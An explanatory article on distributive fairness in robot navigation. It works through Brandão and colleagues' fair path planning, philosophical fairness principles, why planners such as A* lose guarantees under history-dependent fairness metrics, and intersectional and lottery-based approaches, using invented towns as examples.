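# Distributive fairness in robot navigation: why fair path planning takes more than optimising a fairness metric

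## How a robot's route decides who is served and who is burdened

Distributive fairness in robot navigation concerns how a robot's route divides benefits and burdens among the people in the area where it moves. If a rescue drone searches one neighbourhood first, it finds the people there sooner. A driverless taxi service that seldom sends cars to a district leaves residents there waiting. Engineers usually judge routes by time, energy or safety. In *Fair navigation planning*, Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) also asked which social groups a route reaches, and what a programmer can do when it reaches some much less than others.

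### What a path planner does

A path planner is the program that chooses the sequence of places a robot moves through. LaValle (2006), in *Planning Algorithms*, breaks planning problems into states, actions, a starting state, usually a goal, and a criterion. For a mobile robot, the states are mostly the places where it could be, and actions take it from one state to another. The criterion encodes what the user wants from the plan. Sometimes the user will accept any route that reaches the goal, but more often they want the best route by some measure, and then the planner needs a number for every route it compares.

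That number is usually an additive cost, the sum of the costs of the route's K steps: L = l₁ + l₂ + … + l_K. LaValle (2020), in *Discrete Optimal Planning*, likens it to a taxi meter. The cost can be distance, time or energy, and maximising rewards is the same problem with the sign reversed. LaValle also warns that in many applications it is hard even to formulate the right criterion. It is harder still when the criterion must account for who lives along the route.

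Three planning tasks recur in work on fairness. One is the trip out and back on a limited battery, which operations researchers call the orienteering problem. Each place i has a reward Sᵢ, and travelling from i to j takes time tᵢⱼ. The planner looks for the path with the largest total reward whose total time is at most T_max. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of the orienteering problem*, contrast this with the travelling salesman problem, which requires a visit to every location. On a limited trip, the robot skips some places, and the rewards largely determine which. If the reward is the number of residents, thinly populated streets tend to be among the first skipped.

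Coverage planning means planning a route that visits all of an area, as a floor cleaner or a mine-clearing robot must. Everyone in the area is served, but some people wait longer than others. *Coverage Path Planning* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual objectives as path length, overlap, number of turns and energy consumption. None of these depends on who is served last. For example, reversing a route changes neither its length nor its number of turns, but the people who were served first are now served last.

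Fleet routing involves many vehicles and a stream of requests. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Li, Alharbi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a robotaxi operator matches cars to passengers, moves idle cars towards places where demand will probably be high, and sets the order of stops. Operators and researchers measure success by profit, the share of requests served, passenger waiting time and environmental impact. The average waiting time can fall across a city while it rises in one district, particularly one where people order few rides and the operator therefore sends few idle cars.

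### A neutral objective in a divided town

An invented town has 20,000 residents, half under 65 and half over, split evenly between two districts. The centre has 8,000 younger residents and 2,000 older ones, while the outer district has 2,000 younger and 8,000 older. A rescue drone based in the centre can fly 12 kilometres on its battery. It finds 500 people per kilometre in the centre and 400 in the outer district, where the houses are further apart. Crossing to the outer district and back uses 3 kilometres.

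A planner whose objective is to find the most people per kilometre keeps the drone in the centre for the whole flight. The drone finds 4,800 younger residents (48 per cent of that group) and 1,200 older ones (12 per cent), even though the objective does not include age. If both age groups were spread evenly across the town, the planner would choose the same route and the drone would still find 6,000 people, but it would find 30 per cent of each group. The four-to-one gap depends on the segregation and also on the location of the base. If the base were in the outer district, a drone with the same objective would find 38 per cent of the older residents and 10 per cent of the younger.

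Brandão and colleagues observe that robot paths affect groups unevenly because those groups are spread unevenly over the map. Their simulation uses census data for Oxford, where students are concentrated in the centre. They see a precedent in research on environmental justice, the study of how environmental harms and benefits fall on different communities. Researchers have found waste sites clustered in neighbourhoods with low incomes and large ethnic minorities, and have argued that a new metro system in San Francisco worsened poorer residents' access to transport and jobs. Such policies often did not overtly target those groups.

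### Benefits and burdens

A robot's route can benefit people, through a rescue, a delivery or a short wait for a taxi, but it can also burden them. A delivery drone makes noise over the houses it passes, a patrol robot films people on its beat, and a service that visits places in turn delays whoever is last. The household under the flight path may never order anything, so adding up visits can hide the fact that some people bear the burdens of a service that benefits others. Some visits both benefit and burden the same people, as when a patrol protects a street and records everyone in it.

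An observer should check whether the robot reaches some group too seldom when its presence is a benefit, or passes some group too often when it is a burden. Prices can also turn a service into a burden. Brandão and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that charges more per kilometre on routes with a high risk of vandalism or theft. Residents of high-crime areas, who already live with the crime, would then also pay more for the taxi.

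### Protected characteristics and indirect discrimination

Comparing groups requires deciding which groups matter. A protected characteristic is a personal attribute on the basis of which the law restricts unequal treatment, or people consider it wrong. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine: age, sex, race, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage or civil partnership. It does not list income or address. Other countries have different lists. One common rationale for protecting such characteristics is that people should not lose out over traits they cannot control, though this fits marriage and religion only loosely.

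Under the Act, a practice is indirectly discriminatory if an organisation applies it to everyone, it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the person complaining suffers that disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the practice is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". For the drone in the divided town, most of the argument would probably be about the last condition. Finding as many survivors as possible is plainly a legitimate aim, but whether the centre-only route is a proportionate way to pursue it depends on what other routes could have achieved.

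A rule that treats places differently can fall under such a law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2015) considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had put its meters six to seven metres up on pylons in a mainly Roma district, and below two metres elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. The court held that even without any ethnic motive, the practice could in principle be indirect discrimination unless it was necessary and proportionate, and that the protection also covered non-Roma residents who lived with the same high meters. British law has extended protection in a similar way since January 2024. A robot's planner that serves one district less than another also applies a neutral-looking practice by location.

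American regulators have moved in the opposite direction. In December 2025 the Department of Justice (2025) removed "disparate-impact liability", the American term for much the same idea, from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June 2026. The same unequal route may therefore expose its operator to a claim in one country but not in another, so a designer cannot determine whether the route is fair just by looking up the law.

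### Five principles for sharing a robot's time

Whether a measured gap is unfair depends on what counts as a fair distribution. Brandão and colleagues take several views of fairness from political philosophy and express most of them as formulas for two people, where u₁ and u₂ are how well each person does. The formulas also work for two groups. In the divided town, u₁ is the percentage of younger residents that the drone finds, and u₂ is the percentage of older residents it finds.

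Instead of searching only the centre, the drone could search 6 kilometres of the centre and 3 of the outer district, finding 4,200 people. It could also search 4 kilometres of the centre and 5 of the outer district, finding 4,000 people and reaching both groups equally. The table scores each trip under several rules; higher is better.

| Rule | Centre only (48 and 12) | 6 km and 3 km (26.4 and 15.6) | 4 km and 5 km (20 and 20) |
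|---|---|---|---|
| Total: u₁ + u₂ | 60 | 42 | 40 |
| Equality: total minus the gap (α = 1) | 24 | 31.2 | 40 |
| Maximin: the lower of the two | 12 | 15.6 | 20 |
| Total, with a minimum of 15 for each group | ruled out | 42 | 40 |
| Priority: √u₁ + √u₂ | 10.4 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

Telic egalitarianism treats inequality as bad in itself. A planner following this view maximises u₁ + u₂ − α|u₁ − u₂|, where α sets how much total benefit one would give up to close the gap. The strict form requires u₁ = u₂. Applied to groups, this is close to what machine-learning researchers call demographic parity, where every group has the same chance of being reached. When the first person is ahead, the formula equals (1 − α)u₁ + (1 + α)u₂, so with α above 1 the score rises whenever that person loses something, even if nobody gains. Philosophers call this levelling down, and many of them regard it as a reason to reject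 equality as a goal in its own right.

Maximin, which comes from John Rawls, makes the worst-off person or group as well off as possible by maximising min(u₁, u₂). Inequalities are acceptable so long as they improve the position of the worst off, regardless of how much the others give up. Under maximin, the equal trip in the town is better than the centre-only trip, even though the robot finds 2,800 fewer younger people and only 800 more older people.

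A guaranteed minimum is a milder demand, which philosophers call sufficientarianism. In one version, the planner maximises u₁ + u₂ on condition that both u₁ and u₂ reach a threshold m. If m is 15 per cent, the centre-only trip is ruled out and the planner chooses the 6-and-3 trip, but if m is 10 per cent, the centre-only trip is acceptable again. The result depends heavily on m, and the formula provides no way to choose it.

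Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Their formula is g(u₁) + g(u₂), where g is a strictly concave function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root. Because the formula never compares one person with another, taking something from the better off cannot improve the score by itself. In the table, the square-root rule still keeps the drone in the centre, but the equal trip scores highest under g(u) = −1/u, which bends more sharply. "Priority to the worse off" therefore describes a family of rules, and different rules in it can favour different routes from the same three.

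Luck egalitarianism objects to inequality only when it results from luck rather than people's own choices. Brandão and colleagues give it no separate formula. In practice, it means applying the equality rule only among people who are alike in the things they could control. Home address is the hard case for a route planner, because a census map doesn't show how freely a household chose its distance from the drone's base. One household may have moved to a remote farm for the view, while another was priced out of the centre.

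### Why the setting selects the principle

The principles recommend different routes, so a designer needs a reason to prefer one, and Brandão and colleagues look for it in the task. In disaster medicine, the accepted rule is to attend first to the people most at risk. This rule is prioritarian, but how badly off people are depends on their health and shelter before the drone arrives. The square-root row in the table leaves out these factors, so it treats a healthy student and a frail 85-year-old as equally badly off if the drone is equally likely to find them. A team that included frailty in u might well send the drone to the outer district.

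A robotaxi service resembles public transport, where policies often promise a minimum service, so a natural requirement is that no part of the city waits longer than some limit. Differences in service by income may matter more here than differences by age. In a hospital, staff already rank patients by clinical condition, so a robot that divided its time equally among them would be unfair by the hospital's own standards. It might do better to serve top-priority patients several times as often as those in the next category, while giving men and women the same attention. Human dispatchers and nurses already face these choices, but a planner needs them stated explicitly before the robot sets off.

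Once designers have settled on a principle, they can turn it into a fairness metric, a number that measures how far an outcome is from the chosen fair distribution. The planner can then optimise that number as it would distance or time. Brandão, Jirotka, Webb and Luff write that developing fair navigation planners responsibly "requires more than optimizing a fairness metric", and Brandão (2020) repeats the claim for humanitarian robots in a shorter paper also called *Fair navigation planning*. On a modest reading, the claim is hard to dispute, since somebody has to choose the metric and supply the data. The bolder reading is that a planner can score well on a sensible metric and still produce routes that the people affected would have good reason to reject. Whether this is true depends on how metrics behave on real maps and in real services, so evidence could count against it.

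## Fairness definitions written for a path planner

A planner can compute a fairness metric only from its route and map. Brandão and colleagues let it count either visits to places or the people who live there. A hospital that wants its robot to visit every ward can count visits. A rescue team worried about older residents has to count people, which requires census or similar data. Such data may be hard to get after a disaster, but in the shorter paper on humanitarian robots, Brandão suggests that fairness between places may still be worth having in that case.

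### Places and people

A route is a sequence of steps on a map divided into regions π₁, π₂ and so on. The visit count c(πₖ) is the number of steps that fall inside region πₖ. If a robot stands in a ward for five steps, that counts as five visits, so c measures time spent in a region more than the number of separate arrivals.

For people, the planner looks up how many members of each group it expects in each cell of the map and adds them up along the route. Call the total for group a n(a). The group's share of everyone found is then

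r(a) = n(a) / (n(a) + n(b) + …)

with one term in the denominator for every group. In the printed formula the sum runs over steps, so a street that the drone crosses twice contributes its residents twice. A programmer would want to count only the first crossing.

The table lists the main rules for places and for people. q(a) is group a's share of the city's population, g is a concave function such as the square root, and the user chooses the number φ and the target distribution t.

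| Rule | For places | For people |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | – | r(a) = q(a) for every group |
| Maximin | maximise the lowest c(πₖ) | maximise the lowest r(a) |
| Minimum service | c(πₖ) > φ, or region k's share of visits > φ | r(a) > φ for every group |
| Priority | maximise Σ g(c(πₖ)) | maximise Σ g(r(a)) |
| Chosen target | region k's share of visits = φ | distance between r and t = 0 |

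Brandão and colleagues call the last rule affirmative action. In one of their examples, a drone should find younger and older people in a ratio as close as possible to 20 to 80. Demographic parity is the special case in which t is the city's own distribution.

The parity formula compares shares, but satisfying it also gives every group the same chance of being found. Suppose N(a) members of group a live in the city. If the people found mirror the population, and the drone finds 10 per cent of the city's residents, then it has found 10 per cent of every group, so n(a)/N(a) is the same for all of them. The formula does not set the size of that percentage. A drone that finds 1 per cent of every group also satisfies it, so the planner needs the number of people found as a separate objective.

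### What temporal logic means by fairness

Roboticists already had a formal notion of fairness, which concerns only places. It comes from temporal logic, a notation for what must happen during a plan. ◇π means that the robot will be in region π at some point, and □ means "at all times". So □(π₁ ⇒ ◇π₂) requires a robot that visits region 1 to visit region 2 eventually. The formula □◇π₁ ⇒ □◇π₂ requires a robot that keeps returning to region 1 for ever to keep returning to region 2 as well.

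Neither formula sets how often the robot must visit a district. A robot could satisfy both by visiting the centre every day and the outer district only on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, doubling the number each time. Residents of the outer district who see it on day 512 would then wait until day 1,024. Brandão and colleagues describe these formulas as a kind of egalitarianism between places. That seems generous, because a robot that never abandons a district can still neglect it. The formulas would suit a patrol whose programmer mainly wants to be sure that the robot never stops visiting any district altogether.

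### Share of those found, or chance of being found

Brandão and colleagues describe maximin for people as maximising "the probability of being found for the least-likely group", but their formula maximises the smallest group's share of the people found. These two quantities differ, for example, in a city with 900 majority and 100 minority residents.

| | Route X | Route Y | Route Z |
|---|---|---|---|
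| Majority residents found | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Minority residents found | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Smallest share of those found | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Lowest chance of being found | 10% | 5.6% | 1.1% |

Route X gives everyone a 10 per cent chance. Route Y gives minority residents a 50 per cent chance and majority residents 5.6 per cent, so majority residents are worse off than anyone on route X. A planner that follows the printed formula still chooses Y, because the smallest share is 50 per cent on Y and 10 per cent on X.

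Route Z is more troubling because it scores as well as Y under the printed formula and better than X, even though the drone finds 80 fewer majority residents than on X and no more minority residents. The priority rule has the same defect when a planner applies it to shares. With square roots, X scores √0.9 + √0.1 = 1.26, while Y and Z both score 1.41. Priority to the worse off normally does not favour levelling down, but shares add up to one, so finding fewer people from one group raises another group's share.

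The minimum-service rule also has a flaw. Brandão and colleagues give the example of guaranteeing every age group at least a 0.1 probability of being found, but the formula requires each group to make up more than a tenth of the people found. With ten or more age groups, no route can satisfy this requirement. With fewer, a group that makes up 1 per cent of the city's population would have to make up more than ten times that share of the people found.

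Replacing r(a) with n(a)/N(a) in all three rules fixes the mistake by making them about chances, which matches their verbal descriptions. Equal shares might still be the right aim when a robot is collecting a sample and the team wants enough people from each group to compare the groups. The mistake does not affect the paper's simulation results, because the simulated planner uses the target-distribution rule.

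### The printed distance formula

A drone will hardly ever find a set of people that matches the target exactly, so the planner has to measure how close it comes. Brandão and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both build on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)),

which is zero when the distributions P and Q agree and usually changes if they swap places. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the appendix of the paper prints

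½ KL(P‖Q) + ½ KL(Q‖P).

This is in fact the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The two formulas differ most when a route misses a group altogether, which could easily happen with a small census category. The printed formula then divides by zero and gives an infinite distance. The correct formula always stays finite, and the distance based on it is at most 1 with base-2 logarithms (or about 0.83 with natural logarithms).

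Brandão and colleagues write that the distance is 1 when the people found are the exact opposite of the target. This fits the correct formula, not the printed one, so the error may be in the text but not in the program. That is hard to check because Brandão's *Code and datasets* lists no code for this planner among its entries on fairness.

This uncertainty affects what the reported distances mean. When the planner aimed for equal numbers from every census category, the smallest distances it achieved were 0.46 for age and 0.7 for ethnicity. For example, with two groups, a 50/50 target and base-2 logarithms, a distance of 0.46 means a split of about 76 to 24 under the printed formula, but about 95 to 5 under the correct one. Comparisons between routes are probably more reliable than the absolute numbers, since the distance grows under either formula as the distributions move apart.

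### Why standard planners lose their guarantees

Standard planners are fast because they discard most routes. A*, the best known, builds routes outwards from the start, repeatedly extending the one with the lowest estimated total cost. If two partial routes reach the same cell, A* keeps the one with the lower cost and discards the other. Dynamic programming, which builds the best plan from the best plans for smaller problems, relies on the same step.

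In *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World*, Thomas, Shimony and colleagues (2026) set out the condition that makes this safe, which they call isotonicity. If partial route a costs no more than partial route b, a must still cost no more than b after the planner extends both by the same steps. Additive costs meet this condition because adding the same number to two totals doesn't change which is larger. Some costs that are not sums also meet it, such as the danger of the worst step on a route.

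A* can discard the fairer route if it records only the drone's position, because the effect of each step on fairness depends on whom the drone has already found. Suppose a city is split evenly between groups A and B, with 100 residents in every cell. A drone can reach a crossroads through a cell with 60 As and 40 Bs, or through one with 90 As and 10 Bs. The first route is fairer at the crossroads, so A* discards the second. If the next cell has 10 As and 90 Bs, the route A* kept ends with 70 As and 130 Bs, while the discarded route would have found 100 of each.

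*Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025) gives a similar example for planners that use randomly sampled points. The best route to the goal passes through a midpoint, but the planner misses it because a different route to that midpoint is better.

Brandão and colleagues say the problem arises in fairness to people, but several of the rules for places have it too. Under the priority rule with square roots, a first visit to a ward adds 1 to the score and a second adds only 0.41, so the value of a visit depends on the visits before it. The lowest visit count also depends on earlier visits.

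A planner can still easily maximise a weighted sum of the groups' chances of being found, with weights chosen by the designer. Since N(a) is fixed, each group's chance is a sum along the route, as long as the robot doesn't search the same cell twice. But weights cannot always reproduce maximin. Suppose three routes offer the two groups chances of 30 and 5 per cent, 5 and 30 per cent, and 15 and 15 per cent. Maximin selects the equal route, but no choice of weights does, because one of the unequal routes always has a higher weighted total.

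### Remembering whom the robot has found

The most direct remedy is to add the missing information to the state. The state "at the crossroads" becomes "at the crossroads, having found 60 As and 40 Bs". The planner then treats two partial routes as interchangeable only if their tallies match too, so it no longer discards the route that would have ended in parity.

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) prove that adding a finite memory is enough only if the groups' scores can take finitely many values. Temporal-logic rules need very little memory, because the planner has to record only whether it still has to visit region 2. Running tallies could in principle grow forever, but a limited battery limits how large they can get on a trip.

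The trouble is the number of states. If the map has C cells and the robot can find up to m people from each of k groups, there are up to C × (m + 1)ᵏ combinations of position and tallies. For a map of 400 cells and up to 1,000 people per group, the numbers are:

| Groups tracked | Exact tallies | Tallies in steps of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 million | 48,400 |
| 5 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 64 million |
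| 10 | 4 × 10³² | 10 trillion |

Rounding helps a great deal, but a planner that rounds to the nearest hundred at every step will never count the residents of a cell with only 40. The figures also leave out the remaining battery. If the robot can cross its own path, the planner has to track which cells it has searched, and 400 cells allow 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

A well-chosen metric can need much less memory. Tracking the gap between two groups' chances takes only one running number, which records how far one group is ahead. Alamdari and colleagues used this kind of memory in a simulated bank that learned to divide loans between two groups. The bank did best when the training program also replayed each decision as if the tallies so far had been different, and it then scored higher than banks that stored full totals or learned their own summary of the past. But the score compares numbers of loans,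 so it has the same weakness as the printed maximin formula when the groups differ in size.

Memory also allows a planner to assess fairness during a trip. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. In one plan, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B receives the same in the next two. In the other, both receive 10,000 a month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but the first leaves country B without any for two months. The formulas for people in Brandão and colleagues don't account for order either, so a coverage route that eventually reaches everybody gets a score of perfect parity no matter who waited longest. A periodic score, which repeats the comparison every month or every kilometre, would show the difference.

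### Planning for a single trip

Better bookkeeping alone will not remove the difficulty. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) prove in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* that finding the best plan is NP-hard when the objective depends on how often a single trip visits each state. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the computing time growing explosively as the problem gets larger. Their proof uses the subset-sum puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up to exactly a given number k.

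Achieving exact parity can require solving the same puzzle. Suppose a drone flies down a road where k members of group A live, and each side street would add a different number of people from group B. If the city is split evenly between the two groups, the drone achieves parity only if it chooses side streets whose residents add up to k.

The objective concerns a single trip rather than an average over many. This distinction matters because a drone that chooses with equal probability between a route with only As and a route with only Bs is perfectly fair on average, but every trip is as unfair as possible. The average may be what matters for a daily delivery service, but after an earthquake the drone may have time for only one trip.

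Santos and colleagues plan with Monte Carlo tree search. Before each step, the planner simulates thousands of continuations, concentrating on the more promising ones. It takes one step and starts again, so it spends no time on situations the robot will never come near. One small test problem was to minimise the worst of three costs, which has the same mathematical form as maximin across three groups. Tree search averaged 1.07, compared with 1.17 for a policy optimised for the average over endless trips and 1.23 for random moves. It did at least as well as both alternatives on the other eight problems.

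These are modest gains on small problems, and the method is guaranteed to find the best plan only with unlimited simulation. In their tests, Santos and colleagues discount later visits by 10 per cent per step, so a visit at step 20 counts for about an eighth of one at the start. That may suit a rescue, where early help is worth more, but not a patrol. They also warn that the running record of visits may become too large to be practical on bigger maps.

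### Planning with a substitute cost

A designer can also keep the standard planner and change what it minimises. Brandão and colleagues test a proxy objective that scores each cell by how much its residents differ from the city as a whole and adds up the scores along the route. Because this objective is additive, A* is guaranteed to find the route with the lowest total.

The guarantee is for the wrong quantity, because the proxy adds up the imbalance in each cell instead of measuring the imbalance among everyone the drone finds. Suppose a city is evenly split between As and Bs. A route through one cell with 90 As and 10 Bs and another with 10 As and 90 Bs finds 100 of each, but each cell is 40 percentage points away from an even split, so the proxy scores the route at 80. A route through two cells that each have 60 As and 40 Bs has a lower score of 20, so the planner chooses it, even though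 the drone finds 120 As and 80 Bs.

The proxy therefore steers the robot away from segregated neighbourhoods, including those where most members of a minority live. It also gives a cell with 10 residents as much weight as one with 1,000. The damage depends on the map; in Oxford, the proxy roughly doubled the distance from parity. Brandão and colleagues worry that users will trust a planner too much because it comes with a guarantee.

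### Searching for a Pareto front

Their own planner gives up guarantees and evaluates only complete routes. It looks for a Pareto front, the set of plans that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. The objectives here are the number of people found and the distance from the target distribution. For the search, Brandão and colleagues use NSGA-II, a standard evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions through selection and random variation. The procedure is as follows:

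1. The user supplies the map, the start, the goal and the target distribution, and sets the number of waypoints per route (W) and the number of routes in the population (M).
2. The program creates M routes, each consisting of W random waypoints.
3. It turns each route into a full path by adding the start and the goal and filling in the points between.
4. For each path, it adds up the people found, works out each group's share and computes the distance from the target.
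5. It ranks the routes. One route beats another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Unbeaten routes come top, and among equally ranked routes the program favours those with few close neighbours on the front, to keep a variety of trade-offs.
6. It creates new routes by mixing and randomly altering the waypoints of good ones, evaluates them as in steps 3 and 4, and keeps the best M from the old and new routes together.
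7. After many rounds, it shows the user the front, and the user picks the route with the preferred trade-off.

The program measures fairness only once a path is complete, so it can use metrics that A* cannot handle. The user also sees how many fewer people would be found for each improvement in fairness. However, the search may miss better routes, and the program does not show how much better they might be. The number of waypoints limits the shape of the path, since a path with few waypoints cannot wind through every street. The printed steps include no separate check on path length, so a programmer would have to add one for a drone with a limited battery.

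### Keeping the whole route and discarding with care

Some newer planners recover part of the guarantee for costs that depend on history. *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets* (2026) identifies each partial route by the full sequence of regions it has passed through, not just the last one. This avoids the mistake at the crossroads, but the number of sequences grows very quickly. A planner therefore also needs a safe way to discard some.

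Mugford and Gammell (2025), in *A^SAR*, present a path planner for search and rescue at sea that aims to minimise the expected time until an aircraft finds a drifting person. That time depends on where the aircraft has already searched, because searching a patch of water makes it less likely that an undetected person is still there. The planner therefore stores the aircraft's position, its route so far and an updated map of where the person might be. For each partial route, it also computes an optimistic bound on the expected time, assuming that at every remaining step the aircraft could jump to the best cell it might have reached by then. If a partial route cannot beat the best complete route found so far even with these jumps, the planner drops it.

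In four simulated emergencies, with trips of 41 to 60 steps, the planner took between 0.9 and 35 seconds to find the best route. On average, its score for detection time was 39 per cent lower than that of the parallel tracks a certified search planner had drawn up. When allowed to return any route provably within 10 per cent of the best, it took a tenth of a second or less. In a trial on Lake Ontario, a drone following such a route took 150 seconds to find a manikin that had drifted for an hour.

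Mugford and Gammell do not consider fairness, but their bound should carry over to maximin. For each group separately, a planner could assume that the drone can jump straight to the cells with the most members of that group. No real continuation of the route can give any group a better chance, so the lowest of these chances is an upper bound on the route's maximin value. A bound for parity would probably be much weaker. Almost any uneven start could still balance out later, so the planner could rule out few routes until near the end of the trip.

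Comparing partial routes raises the same difficulty. When one of their orderings violates isotonicity, Thomas and colleagues let the planner discard a partial route only if another arrives at least as early for every departure time. The equivalent rule for fairness would discard a route only if the drone has found at least as many people from every group on another. Suppose two routes reach the same cell with the same battery left and the same unsearched cells ahead. On one, the drone has found 30 As and 20 Bs, and on the other, 20 of each. If the aim is to raise the lowest chance of being found, the planner can drop the 20/20 route, because it can never do better than the other. If the aim is parity in an evenly split city, the planner has to keep the 20/20 route, even though the drone has found fewer As and no more Bs on it.

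## Why a route can pass one fairness measure and fail another

Even if a planner always found the best route under its fairness metric, the people along that route might still have reason to complain, because a route can be perfectly even by one measure and very uneven by another. For example, a hypothetical town might have four neighbourhoods of 100 people each.

| Neighbourhood | Ethnicity | Young | Old |
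|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Majority | 80 | 20 |
| N2 | Minority | 80 | 20 |
| N3 | Majority | 20 | 80 |
| N4 | Minority | 20 | 80 |

A robot that delivers medicine has time to visit two neighbourhoods, and it reaches everyone who lives in them. Each combination of age and ethnicity has exactly 100 members in the town, so the numbers reached are also percentages:

| Route | Young majority | Old majority | Young minority | Old minority |
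|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 + N2 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| N1 + N3 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| N1 + N4 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| N2 + N3 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| N2 + N4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| N3 + N4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

### Groups within groups

N1 + N2 passes a metric that checks only ethnicity, because the robot reaches 100 people from the majority and 100 from the minority. But it reaches 80 per cent of young residents and only 20 per cent of old ones. If the operator adds age to the metric, N1 + N4 passes, since the robot reaches half of each age group and half of each ethnic group. Yet young majority and old minority residents have an 80 per cent chance of a delivery, while old majority and young minority residents have a 20 per cent chance.

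People who share two or more characteristics form an intersectional group. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a program that accepts only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of each gender and half of each race, but no black women. They call this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though it can happen unintentionally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews later experiments in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied their constraints on single characteristics while treating intersectional groups very unequally.

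A robot serves whole streets, so its route separates groups less precisely than a program that accepts or rejects individuals. The gap in the town is therefore 80 to 20 rather than 100 to 0, and it would shrink if the neighbourhoods were more mixed.

Counting intersectional groups reveals the problem with N1 + N4, and for a handful of groups it takes only addition. But the planner needs joint counts. If a census table shows that half of a street's 100 residents are old and half belong to a minority, the number of old minority residents could be anything from 0 to 50. The number of groups also grows quickly. The nine characteristics in Britain's Equality Act, with only two categories each, produce 512 combinations, which would average 39 people each in a town of 20,000. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup in a large collection is computationally hard in the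 worst case, although standard learning methods handled 18 protected attributes in a real dataset on communities and crime.

No metric can protect every conceivable subgroup. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. Likewise, any route that misses somebody is unfair to the group of people it missed, so designers have to decide which combinations of characteristics matter. *Exploring Algorithmic Fairness in Robust Graph Covering Problems* (Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that selects people to watch over their neighbours in a social network. The user can set constraints either on joint groups or on each characteristic separately. In the four-neighbourhood town, that choice determines whether N1 + N4 passes. If the user chooses joint groups and requires exact parity, all six routes fail.

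### Taking turns

Most robots, however, make more than one trip. If the robot visits N1 and N4 today and N2 and N3 tomorrow, it reaches everybody in two days. For a daily delivery service, this mostly answers the objection. Somebody still has to wait until the second day, but the operator can alternate which pair the robot visits first.

A designer cannot easily write such a rota by hand for a real road network. In *Beyond Shortest Paths*, Ferrara, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2025) start from the example of a tourist app in Florence that sends everyone from the station to the Uffizi Gallery along the same shortest path, so an ice-cream parlour one street away loses its customers. They propose a lottery over "forward paths", where every step reduces the remaining distance to the destination.

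The program first deletes every road segment that doesn't bring the traveller closer to the destination. It then models probability as a flow. One unit leaves the start, whatever enters a junction also leaves it, and the amount passing through a junction is the chance that a trip will visit it. The program makes the smallest of these chances as large as possible, holds constant any that cannot be raised further, and repeats the calculation for the rest. Each trip follows a route drawn at random from the resulting probabilities.

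In Piedmont, California, an average of 634 forward paths connected two random points. Together they passed through 81 per cent more junctions than the shortest path, and the longest was only 11 per cent longer than the shortest. The table shows how unevenly different methods spread visits among junctions, measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all junctions receive equal visits and approaches 1 when a few receive nearly all of them.

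| Road network | Fair lottery | Random forward paths | Several shortest paths | Extra length of fair lottery over several shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Essaouira | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 6.6% |
| Florence | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 4.0% |
| Buenos Aires | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 5.5% |
| Kyoto | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 8.3% |

In Florence, most of the improvement comes from using more routes, while in Kyoto the choice of probabilities matters more. The extra distance is small in both cities. The lottery does not make the chances equal, because some junctions lie on many more forward paths than others. On the trip from the station to the Uffizi, the chances range from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent.

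This method distributes visits fairly among junctions, not among social groups. A junction counts the same whether ten people or a thousand live beside it, and the robot never visits a place that lies on no forward path. But the method should extend to groups, because a group's average chance under a lottery is a simple sum over the places the robot might visit. A lottery can also do better than the fairest single route. In the earlier example, maximin chose a route that reached 15 per cent of each group. Tossing a coin between the two uneven routes (30 and 5 per cent, or the reverse) would give each group an average chance of 17.5 per cent.

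Lotteries take time to even out. Ferrara and colleagues found that actual visit rates came close to the assigned probabilities after about 100 trips. In the four-neighbourhood town, a robot that tosses a coin between N1 + N4 and N2 + N3 has a 50% chance of repeating its last trip, so a fixed rota is better when the operator can arrange one.

Repetition doesn't help when there is only one trip, or when later aid is worth much less. After an earthquake, a coin toss would give every group a 50 per cent chance of being reached beforehand, but the robot would still reach 80 per cent of some groups and 20 per cent of others. People can reasonably disagree about how far an equal chance makes up for an unequal result.

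### Equality and its price

If the operator insists that all four intersectional groups have exactly the same chance on a single trip, the robot can comply by staying at its base and reaching nobody. This is an extreme case of levelling down, since every group loses.

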